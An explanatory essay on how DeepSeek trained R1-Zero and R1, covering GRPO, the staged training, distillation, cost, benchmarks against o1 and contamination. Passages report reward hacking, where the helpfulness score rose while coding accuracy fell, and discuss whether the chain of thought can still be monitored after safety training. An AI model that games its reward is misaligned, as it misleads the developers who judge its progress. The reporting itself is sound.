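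Suppose ε is 0.2, a common choice in PPO. For the right answer in the example, the first term grows until ρ_i reaches 1.2 and then stays at 2.08, so making the answer even more likely doesn't increase the term. For a wrong answer, the term stops improving once ρ_i has fallen to 0.8. The minimum matters when the model has moved the wrong way. For example, if a wrong answer has become more likely, the formula uses the unclipped ratio, so the update still makes that answer less likely. DeepSeek's own range was probably wider, because the paper's list of contributions credits Zhibin Gou with proposing a large clipping range that improved GRPO's results.

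The last term discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, π_ref. DeepSeek estimates the distance from each answer:

D_KL = π_ref(o_i | q) / π_θ(o_i | q) − log( π_ref(o_i | q) / π_θ(o_i | q) ) − 1

This is zero when both models give the answer the same probability and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. DeepSeek chose 0.001 for R1-Zero, a fortieth of the value it had used for its mathematics model. Every 400 steps, it also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero. The penalty could therefore slow the model's drift, but it did not keep the model close to its starting point. Drift was less risky with fixed reward rules than it would have been with the learned reward models that Gao and colleagues studied.

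GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the model spends 3,000 tokens on a dead end, then notices and reaches the right result, the update reinforces the dead end along with the recovery. GRPO relies on averaging over many answers to identify which habits help. Other researchers later found that its ways of averaging introduce biases.

### Why GRPO has no value model

PPO, the usual algorithm, instead uses an extra network, called the value model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. Each token then gets its own advantage, based on whether the outcome was better or worse than predicted at that point.

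DeepSeek also doubted that a value model could predict the final reward from a partial answer when the chain of thought is long. The more a model revises its work, the harder it is to predict the final answer from a partial one, because the model may later correct early mistakes. PPO also usually subtracts a small penalty from the reward at every token for drifting from the reference model. Longer answers accumulate more of this penalty, so the model may learn to keep its answers short. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the objective instead.

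To compare the algorithms, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion parameters, on MATH. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's parameter λ was 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but came close when λ was 1.0. The lower λ is, the more PPO relies on the value model's predictions instead of the final reward. The direct influence of the final reward on an earlier token is multiplied by λ for every token between them, so only 0.6% of it remains after 100 tokens at 0.95, while all of it remains at 1.0.

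The comparison supports DeepSeek's doubts about value models more than it supports GRPO itself, because most of PPO's disadvantage disappeared once it stopped relying on the value model's intermediate predictions. GRPO still needs less compute and less tuning, which matters a lot for a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek ran the comparison on one task with one fairly small model, so the result doesn't show how PPO would have done at the scale of R1-Zero.

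### The training run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over the whole run. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 correct answers out of 30 to about 23. With a majority vote over 64 answers, accuracy reached 86.7%.

At first DeepSeek cut answers off at 32,768 tokens. At step 8,200 it raised the limit to 65,536, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The rules can't check an answer that is cut off before it reaches a result, so the lower limit had presumably kept the model from getting rewards on the hardest problems. The jump may also explain the preprint's lower score of 71.0%. DeepSeek does not explain the difference, but a score measured before step 8,200 would not reflect the improvement. The preprint's majority-vote score was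 already 86.7%, which suggests that the change mainly made single answers more reliable.

R1-Zero improved mostly on hard problems. Throughout training, DeepSeek measured its accuracy on MATH, whose problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. It rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4, and from about 55% to 90% on level 5.

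R1-Zero scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond and had a Codeforces rating of 1,444, but it was much weaker at following instructions about the form of its answer. On IF-Eval, which tests this, it scored 46.6%, while DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model made from the same base, scored 86.1%. ARC Prize also tested R1-Zero on the abstract puzzles it had earlier given to o1. R1-Zero solved 14% and R1 solved 15%, so leaving out SFT made almost no difference there, though a difference would have been hard to detect with scores that low.

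DeepSeek's figures for the size of R1-Zero's training data are inconsistent. It states that the run's 10,400 steps amounted to 1.6 epochs, or passes through the collection of questions. At 32 questions a step, the run used 332,800 questions, counting repeats, so the collection must have held about 208,000. But DeepSeek's table of RL data lists only 80,000 reasoning questions, or 88,000 with the bug fixes that appear only in the text. Even with another 66,000 questions on helpfulness and harmlessness, which DeepSeek scored with learned reward models that it did not use for R1-Zero, the total is only about 150,000. Perhaps the table describes the data for R1 alone. Anyone trying to repeat the run would need to know the collection's size, because the model sees each question more often if the collection is smaller.

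### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands over the run, although neither reward rule favored length. DeepSeek interprets this as the model learning on its own that more thinking leads to more correct answers. The growth in length fits that interpretation, and the jump at step 8,200 supports it, since accuracy rose when the model had room to write more. But we can't tell from this how much of the extra text was useful, because GRPO reinforces every token of a right answer, including padding.

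To find out what the longer answers contained, DeepSeek asked three experts to list words that indicate reflection, and combined their lists into one of ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". These words appeared five to seven times as often at the end of training as at the beginning. "Wait" hardly occurred in the first 4,000 steps, appeared occasionally until step 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages.

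The count is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the list includes "but" and "however", which are common in any argument. DeepSeek also does not make clear whether it counted words per answer or per thousand tokens. The answers became many times longer, so a count per answer would have risen even if the model had reflected no more often. The late spread of "wait" is harder to explain this way, though it came around the time DeepSeek raised the length limit.

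The best-known evidence is a single passage the model wrote partway through training. The task is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets a fourth-degree equation. Then it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It also writes that it will go through the solution again step by step, and returns to the original equation.

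DeepSeek called this the model's "aha moment" and, in the preprint, described it as one for the researchers too. During R1-Zero's training, no one had given it examples of how to interrupt itself, and Lightman at OpenAI had once doubted he would see a model do so without them. But the famous passage only shows the model starting to re-examine its work, not whether that helped. In the part that DeepSeek printed, the second attempt begins by squaring both sides again, just as the first did, and the excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer. The passage is also unusual in using "I", since DeepSeek reports elsewhere that R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person altogether.

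A single passage also cannot show that RL created the habit. DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model was pretrained on a large amount of mathematical reasoning, and other researchers soon looked for the same behaviour in base models without RL training.

### Step-level rewards and tree search

DeepSeek tried both of the more elaborate methods that people were attributing to o1 before it settled on rewards for final answers. It reported in both versions of the paper that neither had worked well enough.

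Step-level reward models require dividing an answer into steps, which is hard outside neatly laid-out mathematics, and judging whether each step is correct. DeepSeek found that models might not judge steps well enough and that people could not do it on the necessary scale. The model being trained would also learn to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining the reward model would take more computing time and complicate the process. DeepSeek concluded that the benefit did not justify these drawbacks in large-scale RL, but it still considered such models useful for choosing the best of several finished answers, much as Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

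DeepSeek had changed its view since its mathematics work of early 2024, when it found that GRPO did better with scores for each step than with one score per answer. That experiment used a model with only 1.3 billion parameters, and the answers were short. The two findings are compatible, because the problems DeepSeek describes would all grow with longer training and longer chains of thought.

For Monte Carlo tree search, DeepSeek prompted the model to tag the steps in its reasoning so that the search could branch at them. A value model guided the search towards promising steps. DeepSeek then trained both models on the solutions the search found and repeated the cycle, hoping that each round would improve the next, as it had for AlphaZero. But a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every position, compared with at most 361 points for a Go player, so DeepSeek limited how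 many branches could grow from any one point. The search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. Because the value model guided every step of the search, its errors also affected the solutions that both models learned from, and DeepSeek could not make it accurate enough for the cycle to keep improving.

DeepSeek gave no scores for either trial and said its failures did not prove that the methods couldn't produce good reasoning models. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, used the R1 paper as one of eight case studies of how research ideas develop, and recorded the two trials as abandoned branches. They point out that papers usually leave out failed attempts, which makes DeepSeek's account valuable. They also warn that outsiders can use code versions and experiment logs to check the order of events in a project, but not the reasons researchers give afterwards.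 Outsiders have neither the training code nor the logs for R1-Zero.

### Moonshot's Kimi k1.5

Moonshot, another Chinese company, provided some corroboration when it published a report on its own reasoning model in the same week as DeepSeek's preprint. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Moonshot trained with RL on both text and images, without tree search, a value model or step-level rewards. The model scored about the same as R1-Zero in mathematics and did better in programming contests.

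| | R1-Zero | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training before RL | Pretraining only | Pretraining, ordinary SFT, then SFT on a small set of long chains of thought |
| How it compares rewards | Subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation | Subtracts the group's mean |
| Check on mathematical answers | Rule | Learned model that sees the known answer |
| Pressure on length | None | Lower rewards for longer answers |
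| Maximum length | 65,536 tokens | About 128,000 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 77.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.9% | 96.2% |
| Codeforces, share of human entrants beaten | 80% | 94% |

Moonshot's algorithm is a form of mirror descent, a method that improves the model in rounds and penalises it for moving far from where each round began. The formula looks different from GRPO's, but the main idea is the same. The model writes several answers to a question, and the update makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

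DeepSeek had objected that value models predict badly in long chains of thought. Moonshot also left out the value model, but argued that even a perfectly accurate one could do harm. If the model being trained could continue a solution with either a correct step or a mistaken one, an accurate value model would score the mistaken step lower, and the model being trained would learn to avoid it. Moonshot wanted it to make some mistakes and recover from them, because that is how it learns to notice errors. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a solution that takes a wrong turn and recovers still earns the full reward.

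Moonshot's Kimi Team also compared its algorithm with ReST, which, much like STaR, repeatedly fine-tunes a model on the best of its own answers. ReST discards wrong answers, while Moonshot's method trains the model to make them less likely, and it needed fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. GRPO's negative advantages also make wrong answers less likely, so the comparison helps explain why DeepSeek's method achieved so much more than earlier attempts to train models on their own correct solutions.

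As in DeepSeek's run, accuracy and answer length rose together. Moonshot considered the longer answers partly a problem, because they took more compute and the model was overthinking easy questions. It therefore rewarded shorter correct answers more than longer ones, and phased this in because applying it from the start slowed learning. Moonshot also gave the model progressively harder questions and more often repeated the ones the model was getting wrong. To keep a few very long answers from holding up each round, it stopped them at a fixed length, saved the unfinished text and let the model continue in the next round.

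The two companies disagreed most about how to check mathematical answers. The same result can be written in many forms, and a simple rule may reject a correct one. Moonshot trained two models to compare an answer with the known result. The model that reasoned before giving a verdict was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the one that gave a verdict directly, so Moonshot used the reasoning model for the rewards. This means a learned judge can be used in large-scale RL without ruining it, at least when it is given the known answer. DeepSeek came to a similar view in the longer version of its paper, where it describes language models that compare short answers with a known result as a robust defence against reward hacking.

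Moonshot's success with Kimi k1.5 makes it much less likely that R1-Zero's results depended on some peculiarity of DeepSeek's model or of GRPO. It does not test DeepSeek's more striking claim, that RL can work without example solutions, because Moonshot first fine-tuned its model on a small set of long chains of thought generated by prompting. These included planning, reflection and changes of approach, which R1-Zero had to develop without examples.

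## How R1 was made from R1-Zero, and what it cost

R1-Zero solved hard problems but was unpleasant to use. Its chains of thought switched between Chinese and English, perhaps because DeepSeek had pretrained the base model mostly on those two languages. After thousands of tokens of reasoning, it gave the user only the final result. It was also weak at everyday requests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo chooses between two models' replies, R1-Zero won 24.7% of its comparisons, while DeepSeek-V3 won 70.0%. On Aider-Polyglot, which tests edits to existing code, R1-Zero scored 12.2% and DeepSeek-V3 49.6%.

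To make R1, DeepSeek went back to R1-Zero's base model and alternated SFT with RL in four stages. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the model after each stage and called the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. They report the results in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature*.

| | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
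|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest training | RL on the base model | SFT on a few thousand examples | RL on reasoning | SFT on 800,000 samples | RL on all kinds of task |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese high-school olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
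| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval (instructions about form) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 53.6% | 77.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

### Cold-start examples

DeepSeek first needed examples of readable reasoning, which it called cold-start data. It gathered several thousand questions, had R1-Zero write multiple solutions to each, and kept those that reached the right answer without repeating themselves or mixing languages. Annotators turned some of the chains of thought into conversational prose. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote more of them in the same style, translated each chain into the language of its question, and added a short, tidy solution for the reader. People checked the results. This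 account comes from the longer version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The preprint mentioned several sources, including detailed answers DeepSeek got by prompting unnamed models.

DeepSeek says its motive was mainly to make a better product. The examples use "I" because users find a chain of thought more engaging when it reads like a person thinking aloud. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that R1's vivid reasoning mostly reflects its engineers' choices. R1-Zero's chains of thought are therefore better evidence than R1's of what RL produces by itself.

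Contest websites don't publish their hidden test cases, so DeepSeek had to create its own for programming problems. It took 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, another contest site, and had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs to generate test inputs. It used submissions known to be correct to remove invalid tests, then selected tests that caught submissions known to be wrong. This reduces the risk that a faulty program passes, but only for the kinds of mistakes that earlier contestants had made.

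Fine-tuning the base model on the cold-start examples produced Dev1. It followed instructions far better than R1-Zero and won twice as many comparisons on AlpacaEval, but it scored 19 points lower on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute its weaker reasoning to the small number of examples. Dev1 had not been through R1-Zero's RL, however, and its 59.0% on AIME is a large gain over the base model's 15.6% for a few thousand worked examples.

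### RL with a language reward

DeepSeek then trained Dev1 on reasoning problems with GRPO, much as it had trained R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues report that ε, which sets the width of the clipping range, was 10 for this stage, compared with a common value of 0.2. The range therefore ran from −9 to 11. A ratio of two probabilities can't be negative, so the lower end has no effect, and the upper end matters only when text with a positive advantage has become more than 11 times as likely. They also report that a small ε cuts off the training signal from many tokens and hurts performance, while one that is too large can make training unstable.

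To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward for consistency:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

DeepSeek added this language score to the other rewards. An answer with 5% of its words in the wrong language loses 0.05, while one with a wrong result loses a full point. Even the smaller penalty can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. Suppose all four answers in a group are right and properly tagged, and their language scores are 1, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. The advantages are then +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as if only the first had been right. On questions the model already solves reliably, differences in language alone can therefore determine the update.

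DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model over about 5,000 steps. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward, whereas the model mixed languages more and more without it. The reward left accuracy in mathematics about the same and slightly lowered the score on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek accepted the lower score because people prefer text they can read.

The resulting model, Dev2, recovered 15 of the 19 points on AIME and improved on every programming test in the table. It gained little on AlpacaEval and lost almost four points on Arena-Hard, so training on checkable problems did little to improve its ordinary conversation.

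In the preprint, DeepSeek wrote that well-designed cold-start data gave better performance than R1-Zero's. That holds for programming, where Dev2 beat R1-Zero by 13.5 points on LiveCodeBench. On AIME, Dev2's 74.0% is higher than the 71.0% reported for R1-Zero in the preprint but lower than the 77.9% reported later.

### Starting over with 800,000 samples

DeepSeek used Dev2 to write a much larger set of examples, then fine-tuned the original base model on them instead of training Dev2 further. Dev2 wrote several answers to each reasoning question, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones, a procedure known as rejection sampling. Some of the new questions had answers that a simple rule couldn't check, so for those DeepSeek-V3 compared Dev2's answer with the known one. DeepSeek also threw out chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

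This yielded about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, many of them from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. For some of these tasks, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a chain of thought before the answer, but not for simple greetings such as "hello". Almost half of all the samples are on mathematics and about a quarter are on programming. The average sample is 5,355 tokens long, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the amount DeepSeek had used for pretraining.

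The result, Dev3, scored 78.1% on AIME, four points more than the model that generated its reasoning examples. Dev3 had not yet been trained with RL itself. DeepSeek had only trained it to imitate the outputs of an RL-trained model, with the wrong answers removed. STaR uses the same principle, but DeepSeek applied it with a far stronger model and much longer solutions. Dev3 also gained 19 points on Aider-Polyglot, which Guo and colleagues credit to the software-engineering examples in the new data.

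### Learned rewards and reward hacking

The last stage was 1,700 steps of RL on both reasoning problems and general requests. DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning and trained two reward models for the general requests.

The first reward model scored helpfulness. To produce its training data, DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled so that position would not affect the result. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made sure that winning answers were not systematically longer than losing ones. It trained the other reward model to recognise unsafe text, using 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

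DeepSeek used these reward models only in the final 400 steps because training against them for longer had led to what it calls reward hacking. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) shows a run of about 700 steps in which the helpfulness model's score rose while the trained model's pass@1 on Codeforces problems fell.

The plot resembles the curves of Gao and colleagues, but they used a better judge to track the same quality their reward model was meant to score. DeepSeek tracked programming, which the helpfulness model was not meant to score. The plot therefore shows that the training damaged another skill, but not whether the answers also became less helpful to people. Stopping early limits the damage in either case, but also limits how much a developer can gain from RL on tasks without checkable answers. Guo and colleagues describe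 this as an unsolved problem.

Those 400 steps probably account for most of R1's improvement as a chatbot. Over the whole stage, its score rose by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may come from R1 learning to produce answers that score well under that style of judging, because DeepSeek used Arena-Hard's own judging prompt to collect the verdicts for its helpfulness model. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as the judge.

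Guo and colleagues call the stage's gains in mathematics and code marginal. That is true of AIME and LiveCodeBench, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage. The safety training made R1 refuse to answer some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, which lowered its score to 63.7%, below both Dev3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek says R1 would have scored over 70% without the safety training.

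The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model also scored the chain of thought. OpenAI had argued against training the chain of thought for safety, because it wanted to be able to monitor o1's unaltered reasoning. DeepSeek had a practical reason to keep the chain of thought clean, since users could see it, but R1's reasoning is less reliable for monitoring than R1-Zero's.

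### What R1-Zero still did better

After all four stages, R1 was less than two points ahead of R1-Zero on AIME. R1-Zero still scored higher on two of the tests in the table, beating R1 by 75.8% to 71.5% on GPQA Diamond and by 88.1% to 78.8% on the Chinese olympiad. Guo and colleagues mark both leads as statistically significant. The gap on GPQA Diamond is eight or nine of the 198 questions.

DeepSeek ran no experiment to find the cause. Requiring R1 to reason in a readable style and in one language may have reduced its accuracy somewhat, and DeepSeek allows that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what human habits permit. A shorter token limit may also have held R1 back on the hardest problems. DeepSeek limited Dev2 to 32,768 tokens throughout its training, and R1-Zero's accuracy had jumped when DeepSeek doubled that limit.

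### Six smaller models

DeepSeek reused the 800,000 samples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, a process called distillation. It released these models without applying RL to them. DeepSeek says that adding RL improved them considerably further, but it published no scores and left that work to others.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
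|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1,189 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1,205 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1,481 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1,691 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1,633 |
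| Qwen2.5, 32 billion, RL and no distillation | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% | 759 |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 53.8% | 1,820 |

The smallest model, which can run on a laptop, solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o and had a higher Codeforces rating, but it was far behind on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. A small model can evidently learn to work through competition mathematics without the knowledge that a graduate-level science test needs. DeepSeek wrote in the preprint that the 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o "across the board", though GPT-4o was slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond in the preprint's own table. The starting model mattered as well as the size, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen did better on AIME and Codeforces than a Llama model more than twice as large.

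The reasoning samples came from Dev2, not from the finished R1. Dev2 scored 74.0% on AIME. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on these samples, with about a twentieth of Dev2's parameters, came within a point and a half of that score, but it was more than eight points behind Dev2 on GPQA Diamond.

To test whether a model of this size could have learned the same skills without distillation, DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with RL for over 10,000 steps, about as long as R1-Zero. The model reached 47.0% on AIME, roughly level with Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and 25.6 points below the distilled version. The distilled version also led by 17 points on LiveCodeBench. On MATH-500, where all these models scored near the maximum, it led by under three points.

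DeepSeek concluded that for a small model, imitating a stronger one works better than RL and takes much less compute, but that going beyond the best existing models may still take larger base models and more RL. The first conclusion is sound for someone who can already download R1's outputs. But the comparison between the two training methods is uneven, because the distilled model benefited from RL that DeepSeek had done on a model with 671 billion parameters, and the comparison leaves out that compute. DeepSeek also tried only one RL recipe, starting from a base model without any worked examples, so the result doesn't show how well a small model would do with a short round of SFT followed by RL.

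### The $294,000

DeepSeek published the training cost in September 2025, with the Nature version of the R1 paper. It had used 512 H800s (written as "64*8"), which are Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market.

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on the 512 chips. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so this comes to about 101,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 took roughly 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating the SFT data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, so the total of 147,000 GPU-hours would cost $294,000.

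Training R1-Zero accounted for $202,000, more than two-thirds of that total. This counts toward the cost of R1 because R1-Zero generated the solutions on which the cold-start examples were based. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers during training, at just under four cents each, including the cost of updating the model.

The largest omission is the cost of the base model, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts at about $6 million. Turning it into R1 added only about 5% to that. The article's subheading nonetheless gives $300,000 as the cost of the whole model. A company could repeat the process for something close to $300,000 only if it already had a comparable base model.

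DeepSeek's figure also excludes most of the work before the final runs. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a model with about 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and gave no cost for those trials. Its cost table omits the early failures with smaller models, the experiments with tree search and step-level rewards, and the 32-billion-parameter RL run. It also leaves out salaries, the annotators' pay and the purchase of the chips. The $294,000 is an estimate of what the successful runs would cost on rented chips, for a team that already knew which methods worked.

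### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, modify and sell the model. It also published the weights of R1-Zero and the six distilled models, and changed its terms so that customers could train other models on R1's outputs. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, compared with the $60 OpenAI had charged for o1-preview.

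People who download the weights do not get the safety filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. The filter checks the user's message for risky keywords. If it finds any, DeepSeek-V3 reviews the exchange and decides whether to withdraw the answer. When DeepSeek tested R1 with prompts written to get around the model's safety training, it judged 85.9% of the answers unsafe without the filter and 4.3% with it. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 to the public add a similar filter, and it published the instructions it gives DeepSeek-V3.

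DeepSeek called the release "fully open-source", but it published code for running the model, not for training it. Guo and colleagues say samples of the training data are available online. DeepSeek gave the journal's referees the SFT and RL data as an attachment. In the longer version of the paper, it announces that it is also releasing both to the public, but gives "xxx" in place of the web address.

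## Was R1 as good as o1?

DeepSeek headed its release notes for R1 with the claim "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1", but further down the page limited it to mathematics, code and reasoning. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because on most tests of competition mathematics and contest programming the two models' scores were too close to show which was better. But o1 recalled more facts, solved more unfamiliar puzzles and did better at research engineering, and outside testers found at least one mathematics test on which it scored much higher.

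### DeepSeek's table

DeepSeek compared R1 with o1-1217, the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024. The comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* covers 20 tests but includes o1 scores for only 10.

| Test | o1-1217 | R1 | R1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 79.8% | +0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 97.3% | +0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.4% | 65.9% | +2.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 2,061 | 2,029 | −32 |
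| SWE-bench Verified | 48.9% | 49.2% | +0.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 61.7% | 53.3% | −8.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.7% | 71.5% | −4.2 |
| MMLU | 91.8% | 90.8% | −1.0 |
| DROP (questions about a passage of text) | 90.2% | 92.2% | +2.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% | −16.9 |

DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from official reports because, it said, OpenAI's service was hard to reach from mainland China. The two models' scores therefore come from different experiments, and DeepSeek could not ensure that both models were given the same prompts, had the same limit on reasoning length or were sampled in the same way. R1's answers could run to 32,768 tokens. Developers can adjust how much effort o1 spends on a question, and DeepSeek does not state which setting produced the scores it copied.

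About half of the o1 scores are missing from the table. DeepSeek had none for following instructions about format, for the two tests that compare replies to everyday requests, for the Chinese olympiad or for any of the general tests in Chinese, so readers can't judge from the table whether R1 matched o1 on those.

### How much a small gap can tell

Whether a gap between two scores means anything depends largely on the number of questions. If a model solves a share p of n questions, the standard error of its score can be as large as

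SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score's standard error is roughly how far it is likely to be from the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. R1 scored 79.8% on 30 AIME questions, which gives a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. For o1 it is 7.4. When two scores come from separate measurements, the squares of their standard errors add, so the standard error of the gap is √(7.3² + 7.4²), or about 10 points. By the usual rule of two standard errors, one model would have to lead by about 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

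R1's lead of 0.6 points is less than a fifth of one problem. This is no evidence that R1 was better at this kind of mathematics. It is hardly evidence that the two were equal either, since the result could easily have been the same if o1 were several points better.

If DeepSeek had run o1 itself, it could have compared the models problem by problem and estimated the gap more precisely. Much of the uncertainty comes from how hard the problems on the exam happened to be, which affects both models. If the two had identical results on 26 problems and each solved two that the other failed, the standard error of the gap would be just under 7 points instead of 10. The two averages alone aren't enough to make this correction.

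DeepSeek reduced the error from random variation between attempts by averaging 64 answers to each AIME and GPQA question. It had found that always taking the most likely token made R1's output repetitive and its scores less stable. With 64 answers to each of AIME's 30 problems, this variation accounts for about one point at most, but averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 problems.

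This distinction may explain why DeepSeek marks o1's lead on GPQA Diamond as statistically significant, even though the lead is 4.2 points and the formula gives a standard error of about 4.4 for the gap. DeepSeek didn't have o1's individual answers and doesn't explain how it ran the test. If it compared its own 64 rounds of answers with OpenAI's published average, it would have found a clear difference, because averaging over that many answers leaves an error of less than half a point. Such a test shows that R1 would probably score below o1's 75.7% again on the same 198 questions, but not that it would do worse than o1 on a new set.

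The same reasoning applies to most of the other rows. The gap on MATH-500 is four or five problems out of 500, which is smaller than its standard error of 1.1 points. On SWE-bench Verified the gap is one or two problems. Scores on that test also depend on the software that lets the model find and edit files, and DeepSeek used a framework called Agentless for R1. On Codeforces the gap is 32 rating points, which means that the higher-rated contestant should finish ahead about 55% of the time. DeepSeek estimated R1's rating from ten contests, using test cases written by its own experts. Earlier estimates of o1-preview's rating had differed by 170 points depending on who made them.

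On SimpleQA, by contrast, o1's 17-point lead is too large to be chance, because the test has thousands of questions. But the lead probably has little to do with reasoning. The two companies' non-reasoning models were already 13 points apart, with GPT-4o at 38.2% and DeepSeek-V3 at 24.9%. R1 scored five points more than DeepSeek-V3, and o1 nine more than GPT-4o. A chain of thought can help a model recall or rule out an answer, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

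DeepSeek describes the table's results more carefully in its paper than in its slogan. It claims parity with o1 in mathematics, describes a similar pattern in programming contests, and acknowledges that o1 was better on Aider-Polyglot. It attributes that gap to having done little RL on software engineering, where running the tests for each answer takes so long that it slows training.

### Had R1 seen the questions before?

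A model can also score well by memorizing problems and solutions in its training data. The AIME 2024 exams took place early in 2024, and the base model's training data ran up to July of that year, so DeepSeek could have collected the problems and their solutions from the web.

To keep test questions out of its training data, DeepSeek removed any web page or code file that shared a sequence of ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its reference solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts from the pretraining data. For later training, DeepSeek took its mathematical questions only from competitions held before 2023 and applied the same filter to them.

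DeepSeek acknowledges that the filter catches copies but not paraphrases. Someone explaining an AIME problem on a forum may never repeat ten consecutive words of the original, and a Chinese translation would not either. DeepSeek warns that tests published before 2024, which include MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, may therefore be contaminated. The same weakness applies to AIME 2024. Outsiders know even less about o1, since OpenAI never disclosed the problems it was trained on.

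Newer exams are a better check. The AMC 12, a multiple-choice contest that qualifies students for AIME, took place in November 2024, after the base model's training data ended. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1 for anyone to download.

| | Average human entrant | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1-1217 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 12 2024, out of 150 | 61.7 | 84.0 | 98.3 | 141.0 | 143.7 |
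| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| Combined index | 123.7 | 104.0 | 131.3 | 261.0 | 256.7 |

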